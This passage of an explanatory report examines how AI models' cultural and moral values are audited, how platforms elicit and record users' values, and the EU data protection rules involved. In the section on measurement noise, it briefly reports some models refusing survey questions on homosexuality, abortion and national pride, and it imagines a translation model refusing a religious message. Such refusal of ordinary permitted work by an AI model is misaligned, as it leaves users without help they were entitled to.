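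The overall lean of 0.76 and the national gaps are therefore unreliable measurements. Japan's reversal remains, at −0.48, even without the three dilemmas about marriage and women's careers. But the benchmark for the other seven is based on religion, confidence in the government and opinions about women as business executives. The stereotype explanation may be right, but this comparison can't establish it.

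The scores before subtraction are more informative, though they still depend on the judges. Advice averaged 4.23 for the American baseline, 3.91 for Nigerians, 3.68 for Japanese askers and 3.04 for Indians. The models changed their advice considerably for Indians, who received roughly balanced replies, and much less for Nigerians.

### Separating a model's values from noise

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested how much such results depend on the way researchers ask. They asked 12 models ten survey questions and placed the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges countries from traditional to secular values on one axis and from "survival" (economic and physical security) to "self-expression" (personal freedom) on the other. They used 30 versions of the instructions, varying the tone and the description of the respondent, and also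 repeated one version ten times.

Their noise-to-signal ratio compares three standard deviations for each question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeats + variation between wordings) ÷ variation between models

Suppose a model's answers vary by 0.2 points between repeats and by 0.9 between wordings, while the average answers of different models vary by 0.8. The ratio of noise to differences between models is (0.2 + 0.9) / 0.8 = 1.375. Because this is above 1, an auditor can't interpret the model's result as a distinctive trait.

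The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that produced usable answers. Tone alone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, a distance comparable to that between countries. Many of the models were small or old, so this share may not apply to current ones. But larger models were not always steadier. GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of ten questions, compared with two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

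Even so, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map landed in its self-expression half, as earlier studies had found for Western models. This is compatible with the noise because the ratio's denominator measures how much models differ from one another, not from people. If every model leaned equally far towards self-expression, the lean would be real, but the denominator would be close to zero and the ratio very large. An auditor comparing a model with Indians should instead divide by the gap between the two. If that gap were 3 points in the example above, the ratio would be 1.1 / 3, or about 0.37.

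A low ratio doesn't guarantee steady answers either. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its first answer in 25 of 29 rewordings, although the median ratio for that question was only 0.57. Averaging over many wordings gives a better estimate of the model's general tendency, but each user of a platform writes only one version and sees only the answer to that version.

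Llama3.1-8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad left these cases out of the ratio, because counting a refusal as an unchanging answer would make an evasive model look reliable. If a platform's translation model refused to translate a message about religion, the message would not reach its recipient.

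Tests of newer models also find the lean. *More biases of AI models* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026) reports that The Economist gave the World Values Survey to 25 frontier models in July 2026. Most fell in the self-expression half, though Tunguz, an investor who discussed the results, notes that they were far apart from each other. The Economist's *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests* adds that OpenAI's models were more secular than respondents in any country. It also describes a test in which CEFE AI, a research initiative of several faith-based universities, asked 27 models 150 personal and ethical questions. The models brought up religion in 5 to 16 percent of their answers, whereas people thought religious ideas relevant in 45 to 59 percent of cases. A matching model that also tends to leave out religion might treat a crisis of faith as a mental health problem and pass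 over the readers best able to help.

### What language and nationality change

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether a platform can adapt a model just by translating the interface or including a country in the user's profile. The test, run in July, covered four models, 101 survey questions and 13 combinations of language and country. They asked each question in the local language, then added that the user came from the country, then told the model to answer as if it came from there, and finally asked how someone from there would answer. They measured the distance between the model's answer and the population's answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

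Switching language alone barely helped and moved three of the four models slightly further from local opinion. Stating the user's country narrowed GPT-5.4's gap of about 0.34 by only 0.007, compared with 0.031 for role play and 0.073 for asking for a forecast. Forecasting also worked best for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well with all three ways of mentioning the country. Models apparently contain more information about a country's opinions than they use when a user merely mentions living there. The improvement was greatest on religion. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust in institutions.

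Jeripity Venkata's comparison of languages held the country constant and doesn't rely on the faulty benchmark. Using the local language made Claude's advice about 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's about 0.14 points more individualist, while GPT-5.4 showed no clear change. So an operator who replaces one model with another may reverse the effect of writing in Hindi without noticing.

Peer-reviewed research also suggests that language has a limited effect. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) summarises a comparison of seven models across 64 countries and eight languages. Matching the language to the country improved the fit, but the gain was small compared with the advantage that Western countries kept. *Break the Checkbox*, which used both English and local languages, found a closer fit across cultures when models answered freely instead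 of choosing from a list.

A locally built model does not necessarily match local people's views either. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared an American, a Polish and a Chinese model with survey respondents from the three countries. The Chinese model's answers for Chinese respondents were the worst match of the nine model-country combinations. Training the Polish model further on the five groups it represented worst reduced its error by 16.8 percent, but its worst results shifted from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese people. After a correction like this, the operator needs to repeat the audit for every group, including those the model previously represented well.

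### Why a survey average is not a moral target

Suppose a better audit confirmed that AI advice to Indians about arranged marriage is more individualist than most Indians are. Would the advice be wrong?

In the dilemma Jeripity Venkata used, a family has found a match who is educated, financially stable and from a respected family. The person asking has met the match and feels no emotional connection. The family replies that feelings grow after commitment, and has already started making plans.

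An asker's message is better evidence of their values than their nationality is. A survey average describes the asker's compatriots, and the asker may well disagree with it, or at least has found a reason to hesitate. A model that moved its advice towards the average would favor the family's view because it is more common, and would do so most strongly where dissenters have the fewest other people to consult.

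Averages also hide disagreement. If a country divides evenly over a yes-or-no question, either answer is 0.5 away from the population on the scale that Wedgwood and colleagues used. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared ten commercial models with the European Social Survey and found that they matched some respondents better than others, depending on education, income, occupation and religion. Country alone explained about as much of the variation between individuals as all the other traits together, so nationality is informative, but people in the same country don't all hold the same values.

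Even unanimous opinion would not settle whose values a mediating AI should serve, because people can be mistaken about what is right, as Gabriel pointed out. Wedgwood and colleagues warn against treating survey answers as a social ideal. Human rights law also limits how far opinion can count, since it requires the free and full consent of both spouses to a marriage, no matter how many people would excuse a family for forcing one.

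The gap matters most because it may reveal bad assumptions. Advice that suits a Londoner may depend on the asker being able to move out, earn a living and still see the family after refusing. If the asker can't do all of these, the advice fails by the asker's own standards. The asker may also be torn between wanting affection in marriage and wanting the parents' approval. Jeripity Venkata adds the concern that a few models nudging very many people in the same direction could make cultures more alike. That is a reason for developers to have models present more than one view, but it doesn't give the family authority over the asker.

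A reviewer can check for these faults directly by asking whether the reply responded to what the asker wrote, got the local circumstances right, and mentioned options short of acceptance or refusal, such as asking for more time or having a sympathetic aunt speak to the parents. A reply that did all this might score 3, the midpoint of the audit's scale. Under the audit's benchmark for this dilemma, it would then count as 0.6 points too individualist for an Indian asker and 2 points too collectivist for a Japanese one, even if both found it equally helpful.

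## Asking people what they value, and what the record can cost them

Software that matches strangers or ranks posts has to act even for people who have told it nothing about their values, whereas a chatbot can respond to what one person wrote. To find out what people value, designers can hand out questionnaires, infer values from behaviour, have people rate AI answers, or involve them in discussing and designing the system. These methods can suggest different values for the same person. A student who doubts religion might call it very important on a form, go to the temple every week, prefer an AI answer that takes doubt seriously, and keep quiet in a workshop with devout classmates.

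### Questionnaires

A questionnaire measures what people will say about themselves in general terms, often using a standard list of values such as the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's. It reaches many people cheaply but works badly for those whose lives its designers did not imagine. For example, WeNet's questions about housing and transport caused confusion because, as Helm remarks, getting around Ulaanbaatar is different from getting around Copenhagen.

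A separate questionnaire for each country would have avoided this, but the team needed one large, comparable data set to train its matching algorithms. It compromised on a single questionnaire with questions for many ways of living. The questionnaire was enormous, and many students gave up halfway through.

Confused respondents may skip questions or give the same answer to all of them, and a log of where people stop will show if a questionnaire is tiresome. People who never start are harder to notice. Schelenz and colleagues report that WeNet recruited for its phone study from students who had finished the main questionnaire, volunteered for more and owned an Android phone. The project planned to pay only those who kept up their diaries. Each condition is reasonable, but together they favour students with time and patience, whose values may differ from those of classmates who work evenings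 or look after a relative.

### Why the same score can mean different things

Even if everyone understands and finishes the questionnaire, equal scores may not reflect equal convictions. A simple model of an answer is:

answer = baseline + sensitivity × conviction

The baseline is the answer someone with no conviction would give. It is higher where people feel they ought to agree or habitually choose the top of a scale. Sensitivity is how much the answer changes with each unit of conviction.

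Suppose two students in different countries both rate the importance of religion at 7 out of 10. Sensitivity is 1 in both countries, but the baseline is 1 in the first and 4 in the second, so their convictions are 6 and 3. A platform that matches people by score would wrongly treat them as alike. Researchers can compare national averages only if baseline and sensitivity are both the same across countries. If only sensitivity is the same, they can still compare how far students in each country differ from their own classmates.

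Respondents can also understand the same word differently. If "religion" means private belief to one person and family ritual to another, adjusting the numbers won't make their answers comparable.

In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues showed that comparisons between countries can be distorted when people use a rating scale differently. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government. Chinese respondents reported more than Mexican respondents, although Mexicans had recently voted out a party that had ruled for seven decades. The researchers also asked respondents to rate how much say fictional people had, based on short descriptions. When they used these ratings to correct for the differences in scale use, the order of the two countries reversed. The method is useful, but it assumes that respondents understand the fictional cases in the same way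 and judge themselves by the standard they apply to others.

The World Values Survey has a similar difficulty. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods (2016) tested the scales behind its Inglehart–Welzel map and found little evidence that they measure the same thing outside a small group of rich democracies. Christian Welzel and colleagues replied in 2021 that national averages are still informative if they predict what they should, such as how democratic a country is. That is a fair defence of comparing countries, but it does little to justify software that compares two individuals.

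### Inference from behaviour

Observing what people do leaves us to guess their reasons. In a preparatory WeNet study in Mexico, 84 students used an app that recorded phone sensor data and prompted them to report their meals and snacks. According to Schelenz and colleagues, a model could use the phone data to classify how much students felt they had eaten into three categories with 87 percent accuracy. Another inferred whether they were eating alone or with others with 84 percent accuracy.

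Neither result shows what a person values. A student who eats alone may enjoy solitude, have a late class or have nobody to eat with. A phone might detect that someone has skipped lunch for a month, but the reason could be Ramadan, a diet or a lack of money.

This method misses people without a suitable phone and practices that leave no digital trace. It still depends on people's cooperation, because a model needs labelled examples to learn from. The Mexican students responded to only 49.3 percent of the 7,898 prompts.

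A model's failure may become visible only when the model is used somewhere new. Michael and colleagues report that WeNet's models for recognising activities and moods did not transfer easily between countries. Researchers could detect this because students had reported what they were doing and how they felt. An inferred value usually can't be checked this way unless someone asks the person. Behaviour on a platform also depends on what the platform offers, so a user who never sees a discussion of religious doubt has no chance to click on one.

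### Ratings of AI answers

Language model developers often learn people's preferences by having them rate or compare the models' answers. This measures which of the available answers a person likes in a particular conversation, which can differ from what the person says they want.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) draws on 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023, they described what they wanted from an AI and then rated answers from 21 models in 8,011 conversations. Their stated preferences only weakly matched their ratings, though the choice of topics and the design of the task may explain some of the difference. Participants also disagreed about whether an AI should reflect their values at all. They rated the importance of this at 54 out of 100 on average, compared with 86 to 89 for qualities such as factual accuracy.

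The models are now old, but the finding that the choice of raters changes the outcome is still relevant. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower in Asia. Preferences differed even among 14 people who asked much the same question, "Does God exist?"

Kirk and colleagues also simulated a small group choosing one model for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose, average satisfaction across the US sample tended to be higher than when a representative group of 100 Americans did, but non-white participants were worse off, which an operator who checked only the average would have missed.

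PRISM included only English speakers, and its participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Recruiting more widely would help, but *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) points out that raters can still choose only from the answers they see. If someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and every available answer is secular, the ratings cannot show that the person wanted one that drew on their faith.

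The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers written to express different values. Both traditional and secular answers had substantial support in every country. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their scores fell in the secular, self-expression quarter of the Inglehart–Welzel map, a range that covered only 41 percent of people's scores. This figure may overstate the mismatch, because the main analysis left out cases in which people chose an ordinary model answer over the specially written ones.

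When a model generated four answers independently, the set contained at least one traditional answer only 15 percent of the time on average. Asking it to write four answers that represented diverse values raised this to 60 percent. Models fine-tuned on the independently generated sets barely moved towards a target value, while those fine-tuned on the varied sets beat the original model in about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. An AI judge supplied the preferences and decided the comparisons in this fine-tuning experiment, so the results show what models can learn, but not whether users would be happier.

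The slant that auditors find in language models can persist after further human feedback. For example, a devout rater who sees four secular answers picks the least bad one, and the data set records a vote for a secular answer.

Zhang and colleagues used varied answers to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement about the same case. Raters explained 44 percent of their choices, and these explanations could show when they wanted none of the options. But the only Indian language is Hindi, so the dataset excludes a student in Kerala who is comfortable only in Malayalam.

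OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to use people's rankings of answers to revise the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked four possible answers to prompts on contested subjects. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals and rejected or postponed others.

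Participants never reviewed the document, so the 80 percent figure does not mean that they approved 80 percent of its rules. OpenAI chose the prompts, and the model that applied the rules had already been trained on data about human preferences. All participants also had to read English. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not ask them whether its final proposals matched what they had meant.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later release from the same project, contains people's reasons as well as their rankings. It has about 15,000 criteria for good answers, covering 986 prompts. A condensed version has up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes a request for relevant Islamic context and a request to avoid religious commentary, but the condensed version omits both.

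In a follow-up test, the full version matched the crowd's ranking of pairs of answers 75 percent of the time and the condensed version 76 percent. Removing minority views did not lower the accuracy score because the test measured agreement with the crowd.

### Deliberation and co-design

Ratings collect one person's reaction at a time. Deliberative methods measure what people think after they learn about an issue and hear other people's reasons. Organisers of James Fishkin's deliberative polls, for instance, survey a random sample before and after discussion to see which opinions changed. Co-design goes further by letting participants help decide what the system is for, which can reveal that the designers were asking the wrong question.

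WeNet's partners in Mexico made local adaptation a condition of taking part. More than 70 percent of adults in Mexico are overweight or obese, and interviews and focus groups with students showed that eating habits were a major concern, so the team built the study around healthier eating. Helm reports exceptionally high participation. Of the 122 students who came to introductory workshops, 84 joined. The choice of topic probably helped, but the workshops and the committed local team may have helped too, and there is no comparable figure from a site where the topic was imposed.

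The partners in Paraguay wanted to do something similar with car sharing among students, but they raised the idea later, when it proved too complicated to carry out. Instead they received "Asking for Help", the default scenario that European partners had devised. Under EU funding rules, partners outside the EU could receive only small amounts, mostly for collecting data, and India received nothing. A consultation has clearly failed if the budget and schedule have already ruled out a proposal by the time local people make it.

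Asking people what they value can also fail in less visible ways. Schelenz and colleagues note that heavy workloads, poor mental health and caring duties can keep students from taking part, and that single parents, immigrants and students with disabilities may lack the support they need. Those who do come may not speak freely. Devout students at a workshop could agree that the platform should block questions about religious doubt without learning that three people in the room have doubts. Organisers can check for this by collecting anonymous answers before and after the discussion.

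### What categories leave out

After a platform asks people what they value, it has to record the answers, and the record can misrepresent even people who answered honestly. Some people fit no available label, and others fit one only for a while. If a student began doubting their faith two years ago but their profile still lists them as "Hindu, devout", the platform will keep sending their questions to the wrong readers.

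Recording practices instead of demographic traits, as WeNet did, doesn't remove the problem, because practices need boundaries too. Schelenz and colleagues give the example of walking. The category "walking" includes nearly everyone, so it doesn't help tell people apart, while "walking with shoes on" excludes people who go barefoot. Similarly, "praying" covers both a daily discipline and a whispered prayer before an exam, while "praying at a place of worship" leaves out people who pray at home. Designers can test a definition by asking people near its edges whether it describes them.

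The data may not include anyone who follows a rare practice. If 1 percent of students follow it, a random sample of 84 has about a 43 percent chance (0.99⁸⁴) of including none of them. In a sample of 300, the chance falls to about 5 percent, but the sample would include only three of them on average, too few for a model to learn how those students differ from one another.

A popularity-based ranking can then make the gap worse. Schelenz and colleagues quote a young person who noticed that Latino friends' posts about their holidays got less reaction than posts about Christmas. If the software shows such posts to fewer people and their authors stop writing them, it will look in later data as if nobody was interested. Collecting extra data from minorities can correct this, but it also puts their privacy at risk, because three people with an unusual practice are easy to identify.

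### Exposure and European law

For some people, an accurate record is more dangerous than a wrong one. WeNet let people ask questions anonymously, which hid their identity from readers. But if the operator keeps a log linking questions to accounts, that log also shows who thought they had something to hide. Kirk and colleagues replaced participants' names with codes and prohibited attempts to identify them, but they acknowledge that privacy risks remain. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page from the German news outlet Netzpolitik, lists a 2026 report that a Microsoft subsidiary had to pay a record fine over sensitive data from Grindr, a gay dating app.

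Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. There are ten exceptions, and the most useful one for a platform is explicit consent to one or more specified purposes, unless EU or national law rules out consent. A student who lets the platform use a religious profile to choose readers has not agreed to let it use the profile to train another model. Other exceptions cover data that people have clearly made public themselves, and some research with a basis in law and suitable safeguards.

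On 1 August 2022, in case C-184/20, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that Article 9 also covers data that reveal such facts indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online. The declarations named each official's spouse or partner, so a reader could work out the official's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was looking for it.

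If a platform infers from a month of skipped lunches that a student is Muslim, it is processing data about religion, even if the inference is wrong and the student is dieting. It is still unclear how far this reasoning extends, because a determined analyst could learn something sensitive from almost any detailed record of behaviour.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has two narrower rules. Article 26(3) forbids online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses Article 9 data, even with their consent. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, though it need not be the default. A platform counts as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the European Commission has formally designated it. Neither rule stops a platform from using religion to match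 people who have given explicit consent. Most small companies are exempt from the advertising ban, and an app the size of WeNet's would be far below the threshold for Article 38.

These laws may not protect the student in Kerala. The GDPR applies to operators established in the EU wherever their users live, but it generally applies to other companies only when they offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. India's 2023 data protection act has no special category for information about religion or sexuality.

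The EU's 2026 reforms had not changed any of these provisions by mid-November. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a bill that would amend the GDPR and several other laws. The bill's proposed Article 9(2)(k) would create an exception for sensitive data that appear incidentally in AI training, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position in October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council would allow sensitive data in AI training with new safeguards, but Parliament still had to settle its position before negotiations could start. On 17 November, *Digitaler Omnibus* still listed the GDPR changes as planned. A March draft from the Council of the EU (2026) would not amend the DSA.

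An exception for incidental data would not help a platform that sets out to record people's beliefs, but it might make training a model on posts where users discuss their beliefs easier.

An operator can reduce the danger by recording less than the law permits. WeNet's chat pilots, for example, collected only location from the phone's sensors, because one feature needed it. To deliver a question about religious doubt, the software needs a record of who accepts questions on religion, but not of what anyone believes. Even a list of willing readers can be revealing if few people join it, so a broader setting such as "personal questions" would be safer, though it would match questions to readers less precisely.

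Auditing is harder without sensitive data, because checking whether a system treats Muslim and Hindu users alike usually requires knowing their religion. A separate bill to amend the EU's AI Act would permit using such data to detect bias, and Digital Policy Alert records that Parliament passed it in 2026 by 423 votes to 57. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reports that the Council wanted to allow this only when strictly necessary. An operator could often meet that standard by testing with invented profiles first, then asking volunteers to disclose their religion only for the audit and deleting their answers afterwards.

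## Ways to write values down so that a machine can use them

Once people have told a platform what they value, the platform has to record it in a form its software can use. A value representation is any machine-readable record of values or norms, such as a number, a rule or a page of prose. Researchers have developed at least seven kinds, and each keeps only some of the information.

One way to compare them is to write the same instruction in each. Suppose the student with religious doubts tells the platform, "Do not send my question about religious doubt to people from my congregation." This instruction contains a topic, a group of people and the student's relation to that group. Its unstated purpose is presumably to keep the student's family from finding out.

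### Profiles and distances

WeNet's basic record was a profile made up of many fields. Michael and colleagues describe each person as a point in a space with one dimension per field, and a distance measure tells the software how different two people are. A common measure is:

distance = √(w₁(a₁ − b₁)² + w₂(a₂ − b₂)² + …)

Here a and b are the two people's values for each field, and w is the weight a designer gives that field. WeNet's pilot sites handled this weighting differently. Osman, Rosell i Gui and Sierra (2023) report in *Diversity in Online Interactions* that the London pilot weighted the dimensions of difference, while the Danish and Mongolian pilots treated some dimensions as primary and satisfied those first.

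Suppose the only relevant field is the importance of religion, scored from 0 to 1. The asker scores 0.4, a devout member of the congregation 0.9, and a student in another city 0.5. If the asker requests readers with different beliefs, the software prefers the member of the congregation. If the asker requests readers with similar beliefs, it prefers the student, but it may also choose a wavering member of the congregation who tells other people.

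WeNet also let askers request socially distant readers, which comes closer to the instruction. But each site defined social closeness differently, and Osman and colleagues were unsure when to base it on past relations and when on similar academic circles. Neither definition shows whether two people attend the same temple. A designer could add a field for congregation and exclude readers who share the asker's, but that rule would make the measure of social distance irrelevant.

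### A fixed inventory of values

Designers can take fields from psychology instead of inventing their own. Schwartz's theory of basic values holds that people across cultures recognise the same values but rank them differently. The 1992 version had ten values, which Schwartz and colleagues divided into 19 in 2012. The theory arranges the values in a circle, so that neighbouring values have similar motives and opposite values tend to conflict.

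| Part of the circle | Values | Opposite part |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independent thought, independent action, stimulation, pleasure | Conservation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power over people, power over resources, face (protecting one's public image) | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Personal security, security of society, tradition, obeying rules, not upsetting others, humility | Openness to change |
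| Self-transcendence | Caring for close people, being dependable, equality and justice, protecting nature, tolerance | Self-enhancement |

Pleasure, face and humility lie on the borders between parts, so their placement in the table is approximate.

In Schwartz's questionnaires, respondents read descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it is important to form their own opinions, and rate how similar they are to each one. Researchers then subtract each respondent's overall average from their score for each value. Someone who scores 5 on tradition gets 0 if their average is 5, and +1.5 if it is 3.5. This corrects for people who rate everything highly, but not for differences in how people understand the descriptions.

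The circle shows how priorities tend to go together across many people, but one person can still care strongly about values on opposite sides. A student who loves their family's traditions and also wants to think independently may have religious doubts because both matter to them.

Osman and d'Inverno (2024) write in *A Computational Framework for Human Values* that despite much research on value alignment, nobody had proposed a foundational computational model of human values. They propose one based on social psychology. A shared inventory of values gives different programs a common vocabulary, which a feed can use, for example, to rank posts.

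The inventory has no field for the instruction itself. It might record that the asker cares about independent thought, personal security and not upsetting others, which would help explain the request. But another student with the same scores might trust the congregation more than anyone else and want its members to answer.

### Lists of what a situation involves

An inventory describes a person in general, whereas *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) lists the values, rights and duties at stake in a particular situation. Values are goods that people pursue, rights are claims against others, and duties are obligations to others. A label shows whether each entry supports the action, opposes it or could do either. If someone lies to protect a friend's feelings, honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it.

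GPT-4 wrote about 218,000 entries for 31,000 situations, and the researchers used them to train a much smaller model called Kaleido. For a new situation, their system generates 100 candidate entries, then removes those that Kaleido rates as irrelevant and any near-duplicates.

When three people checked each entry in a sample, all three approved 91 percent of the entries and 87 percent of the labels. Annotators suggested a missing entry only 0.35 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence that the lists are complete, because people who have just read a plausible list may not notice what it leaves out. Sorensen and colleagues also asked 613 people from varied backgrounds about 100 of the situations. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they agreed, though GPT-4 had proposed every value they judged.

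For the instruction, the situation would be "sending a question about religious doubt to the asker's congregation". A plausible list would include privacy and the duty to keep confidences as reasons against sending it, and belonging and the congregation's duty to care for its members as reasons for. This is useful to a designer who had thought of only one side. But the list has no weights, and the asker has already refused. A system that consulted only the list would treat that refusal as one consideration among several and might overrule it.

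### If-then norms

A rule can record the decision itself. Osman and colleagues explain that WeNet wrote its norms as if-then statements. The conditions refer to things the app knows, such as a profile field or whether somebody has answered, and the consequences are actions the app can take. The instruction becomes:

IF this asker sent the question AND its topic is religious doubt AND the candidate belongs to the asker's congregation, THEN do not send it to the candidate.

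The norm engine checks each action against the community's rules and members' own rules, such as one that keeps a request away from people the asker has blocked. Each rule states the explicit instruction in full, and a reviewer can later check whether the software obeyed it. The WeNet team could also change the rules while the app was running, and did so after the deadline for finishing the app. The rules were harder to explain to users because clear explanations left out details.

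To apply this rule, the platform must keep a record of who belongs to the congregation, which data protection law restricts and the asker may fear. A list of blocked people would reveal less, but the asker would have to name every member and keep the list up to date. The rule also doesn't state its purpose, so it would let the question go to a cousin who attends another temple but phones the asker's mother every Sunday.

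Rules can conflict as well. Helm and colleagues proposed writing ethical considerations as arguments that can defeat one another. Under their protection argument, the system must limit who receives a request about a sensitive subject, such as religion or health. Under their inclusion argument, limiting the recipients is unethical when a request concerns shared resources, such as education. Both apply when a student asks how to move an exam that falls on a religious holiday. Which argument wins depends on the weights designers give the underlying values. This approach records those weights and lets designers add an exception without rewriting the whole system.

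A personal rule may also conflict with a community's, for example if a religious group wants its elders to see every question about faith. *Empowering Users in Online Open Communities* (Osman, Chenu-Abente and colleagues, 2021) proposes an architecture that would respect individuals' requirements and privacy without violating the community's ethical code. Someone still has to write the ethical code and decide which personal rules it can override.

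### Calculating whether a norm serves a value

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, define mathematically how well a norm serves a value. They describe the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A person's value is then a set of preferences between states. Prf(s, s′) is a number from −1 to 1 that says how much better or worse state s′ is than state s by the standard of that value. A norm changes which states people can reach. Its alignment with the value is the average preference across all the steps on all the paths that are possible under the norm:

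alignment = (sum of Prf over every step of every path) ÷ (total number of steps)

Suppose the asker's value is freedom to think about religion. The platform delivers the question to one reader, who then reacts, so each path has two steps. The asker might score them like this:

| Path | Delivery | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider answers helpfully | 0 | 0.6 |
| An outsider ignores the question | 0 | 0 |
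| A member of the congregation answers helpfully | 0 | 0.6 |
| A member of the congregation tells the family | 0 | −1 |

Without the rule, all four paths are possible and the alignment is (0.6 + 0 + 0.6 − 1) / 8 = 0.025. With the rule, only the two outsider paths remain and the alignment is 0.6 / 4 = 0.15. The rule therefore improves alignment by 0.125.

This calculation treats all paths as equally likely, a simplification that Sierra and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose instead that half of the possible readers are outsiders, and half of those would answer. Among congregation members, 98 percent would answer helpfully and 2 percent would tell the family. If we weight the paths by these probabilities, the alignment is about 0.22 without the rule and 0.15 with it, so the rule now seems to make things worse.

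The asker may still reasonably want the rule, because a family's reaction can be disastrous and a good answer is only pleasant. But the scale stops at −1, so the rule would score higher only if the asker rated a helpful answer below about 0.04. Few users would guess that they need to do this, so a designer who relies on such scores should check them against users' actual choices.

The result also depends on whose preferences go into the formula. An elder who thinks doubters need guidance might score the same paths very differently. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) uses a similar definition and averages preferences across people. If the rule scores 0.15 for the asker and −0.15 for the elder, the average is zero, which looks like indifference even though both care a great deal.

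Even one person's value can be written as several formulas. Sierra and colleagues compared tax rules in a repeated game in which two players either cooperate or defect. They defined "equality" in four ways, ranging from a strict preference for equal gains to a preference for one's own gain regardless of equality. In one version of the game, the player whose values they measured always cooperated and the other chose at random. A tax that took a larger share of larger gains ranked highest under the strict definition, while no tax at all ranked highest under the self-interested one. A machine therefore can't work out which rule to prefer from a profile that contains only "equality: 0.8".

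### Learning what the words in a norm mean

The rule about the congregation works only if the software can recognise a question about religious doubt. "Why do we fast?" might express doubt, or it might come from a devout student preparing a talk. A ban on hate speech also depends on interpretation, and WeNet's approach was to learn from the community what counts as hate speech.

*Ensemble and Incremental Learning for Norm Violation Detection* (Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer, 2022) describes how software can learn a norm from examples of behaviour, each labelled as a violation or not. Violations are rare, so a program could be right most of the time by never reporting any. To prevent this, the method divides the acceptable examples into groups as large as the set of violations, then combines each group with all the violations. If 70 of 1,000 examples are violations, the other 930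 make about 13 groups. A separate neural network learns from each balanced set, and the networks vote on new cases.

Members can correct a label, and the software treats their correction as the truth. It repeats corrected examples in the training data to give them more weight. It also keeps learning from recent behaviour without storing the old data, so its model of the norm changes as the community's norm does.

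The researchers tested the method on edits to Wikipedia, about 7 percent of which were vandalism, and found that it could learn what counted as vandalism even as the standard changed. Hate speech is probably harder, because people who agree that an edit is vandalism may disagree about whether a remark about a religion is hateful. The software also can't distinguish a community that has come to understand a harm better from one that has turned against a minority. Because it relies on recent data, a campaign of false reports could quickly change the norm it learns. An operator could protect against this by keeping a fixed set of test cases, including some from minorities, and having a person review any change in how the software classifies them.

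### Written policies

A platform can also have a language model interpret a written policy. The platform then records the instruction word for word. If the asker adds "because my family must not find out", the model may infer that the cousin is a bad choice too.

Developers also use written principles in training. In a method called constitutional AI, a language model compares possible answers according to a list of principles, and the comparisons become training data for the model that users will talk to. The principles then influence that model even when the list isn't in its prompt.

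Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that such principles are vague. When members of the public helped write a constitution, one statement with broad support was that the AI should be fun. Several principles can also apply to the same case with no ranking among them, so it is hard to tell which one produced an answer.

This criticism is strongest for short lists. OpenAI's Model Spec is much longer and contains worked examples, which leave less room for interpretation. But even a detailed document doesn't show how the model will interpret it. Small changes in wording can change a model's answers, so two students who phrase the same instruction differently might get different protection. When an instruction has serious consequences, the platform could have the model rewrite it as an if-then rule and ask the student to confirm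 the rule.

### Graphs of wiser values

Klingefjord and colleagues propose a moral graph that records which values people consider wiser than others in a given context. They define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing and that matter to them for more than practical reasons. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs it to be open for purely practical reasons, but looking for a place that allows an intimate conversation may express a value.

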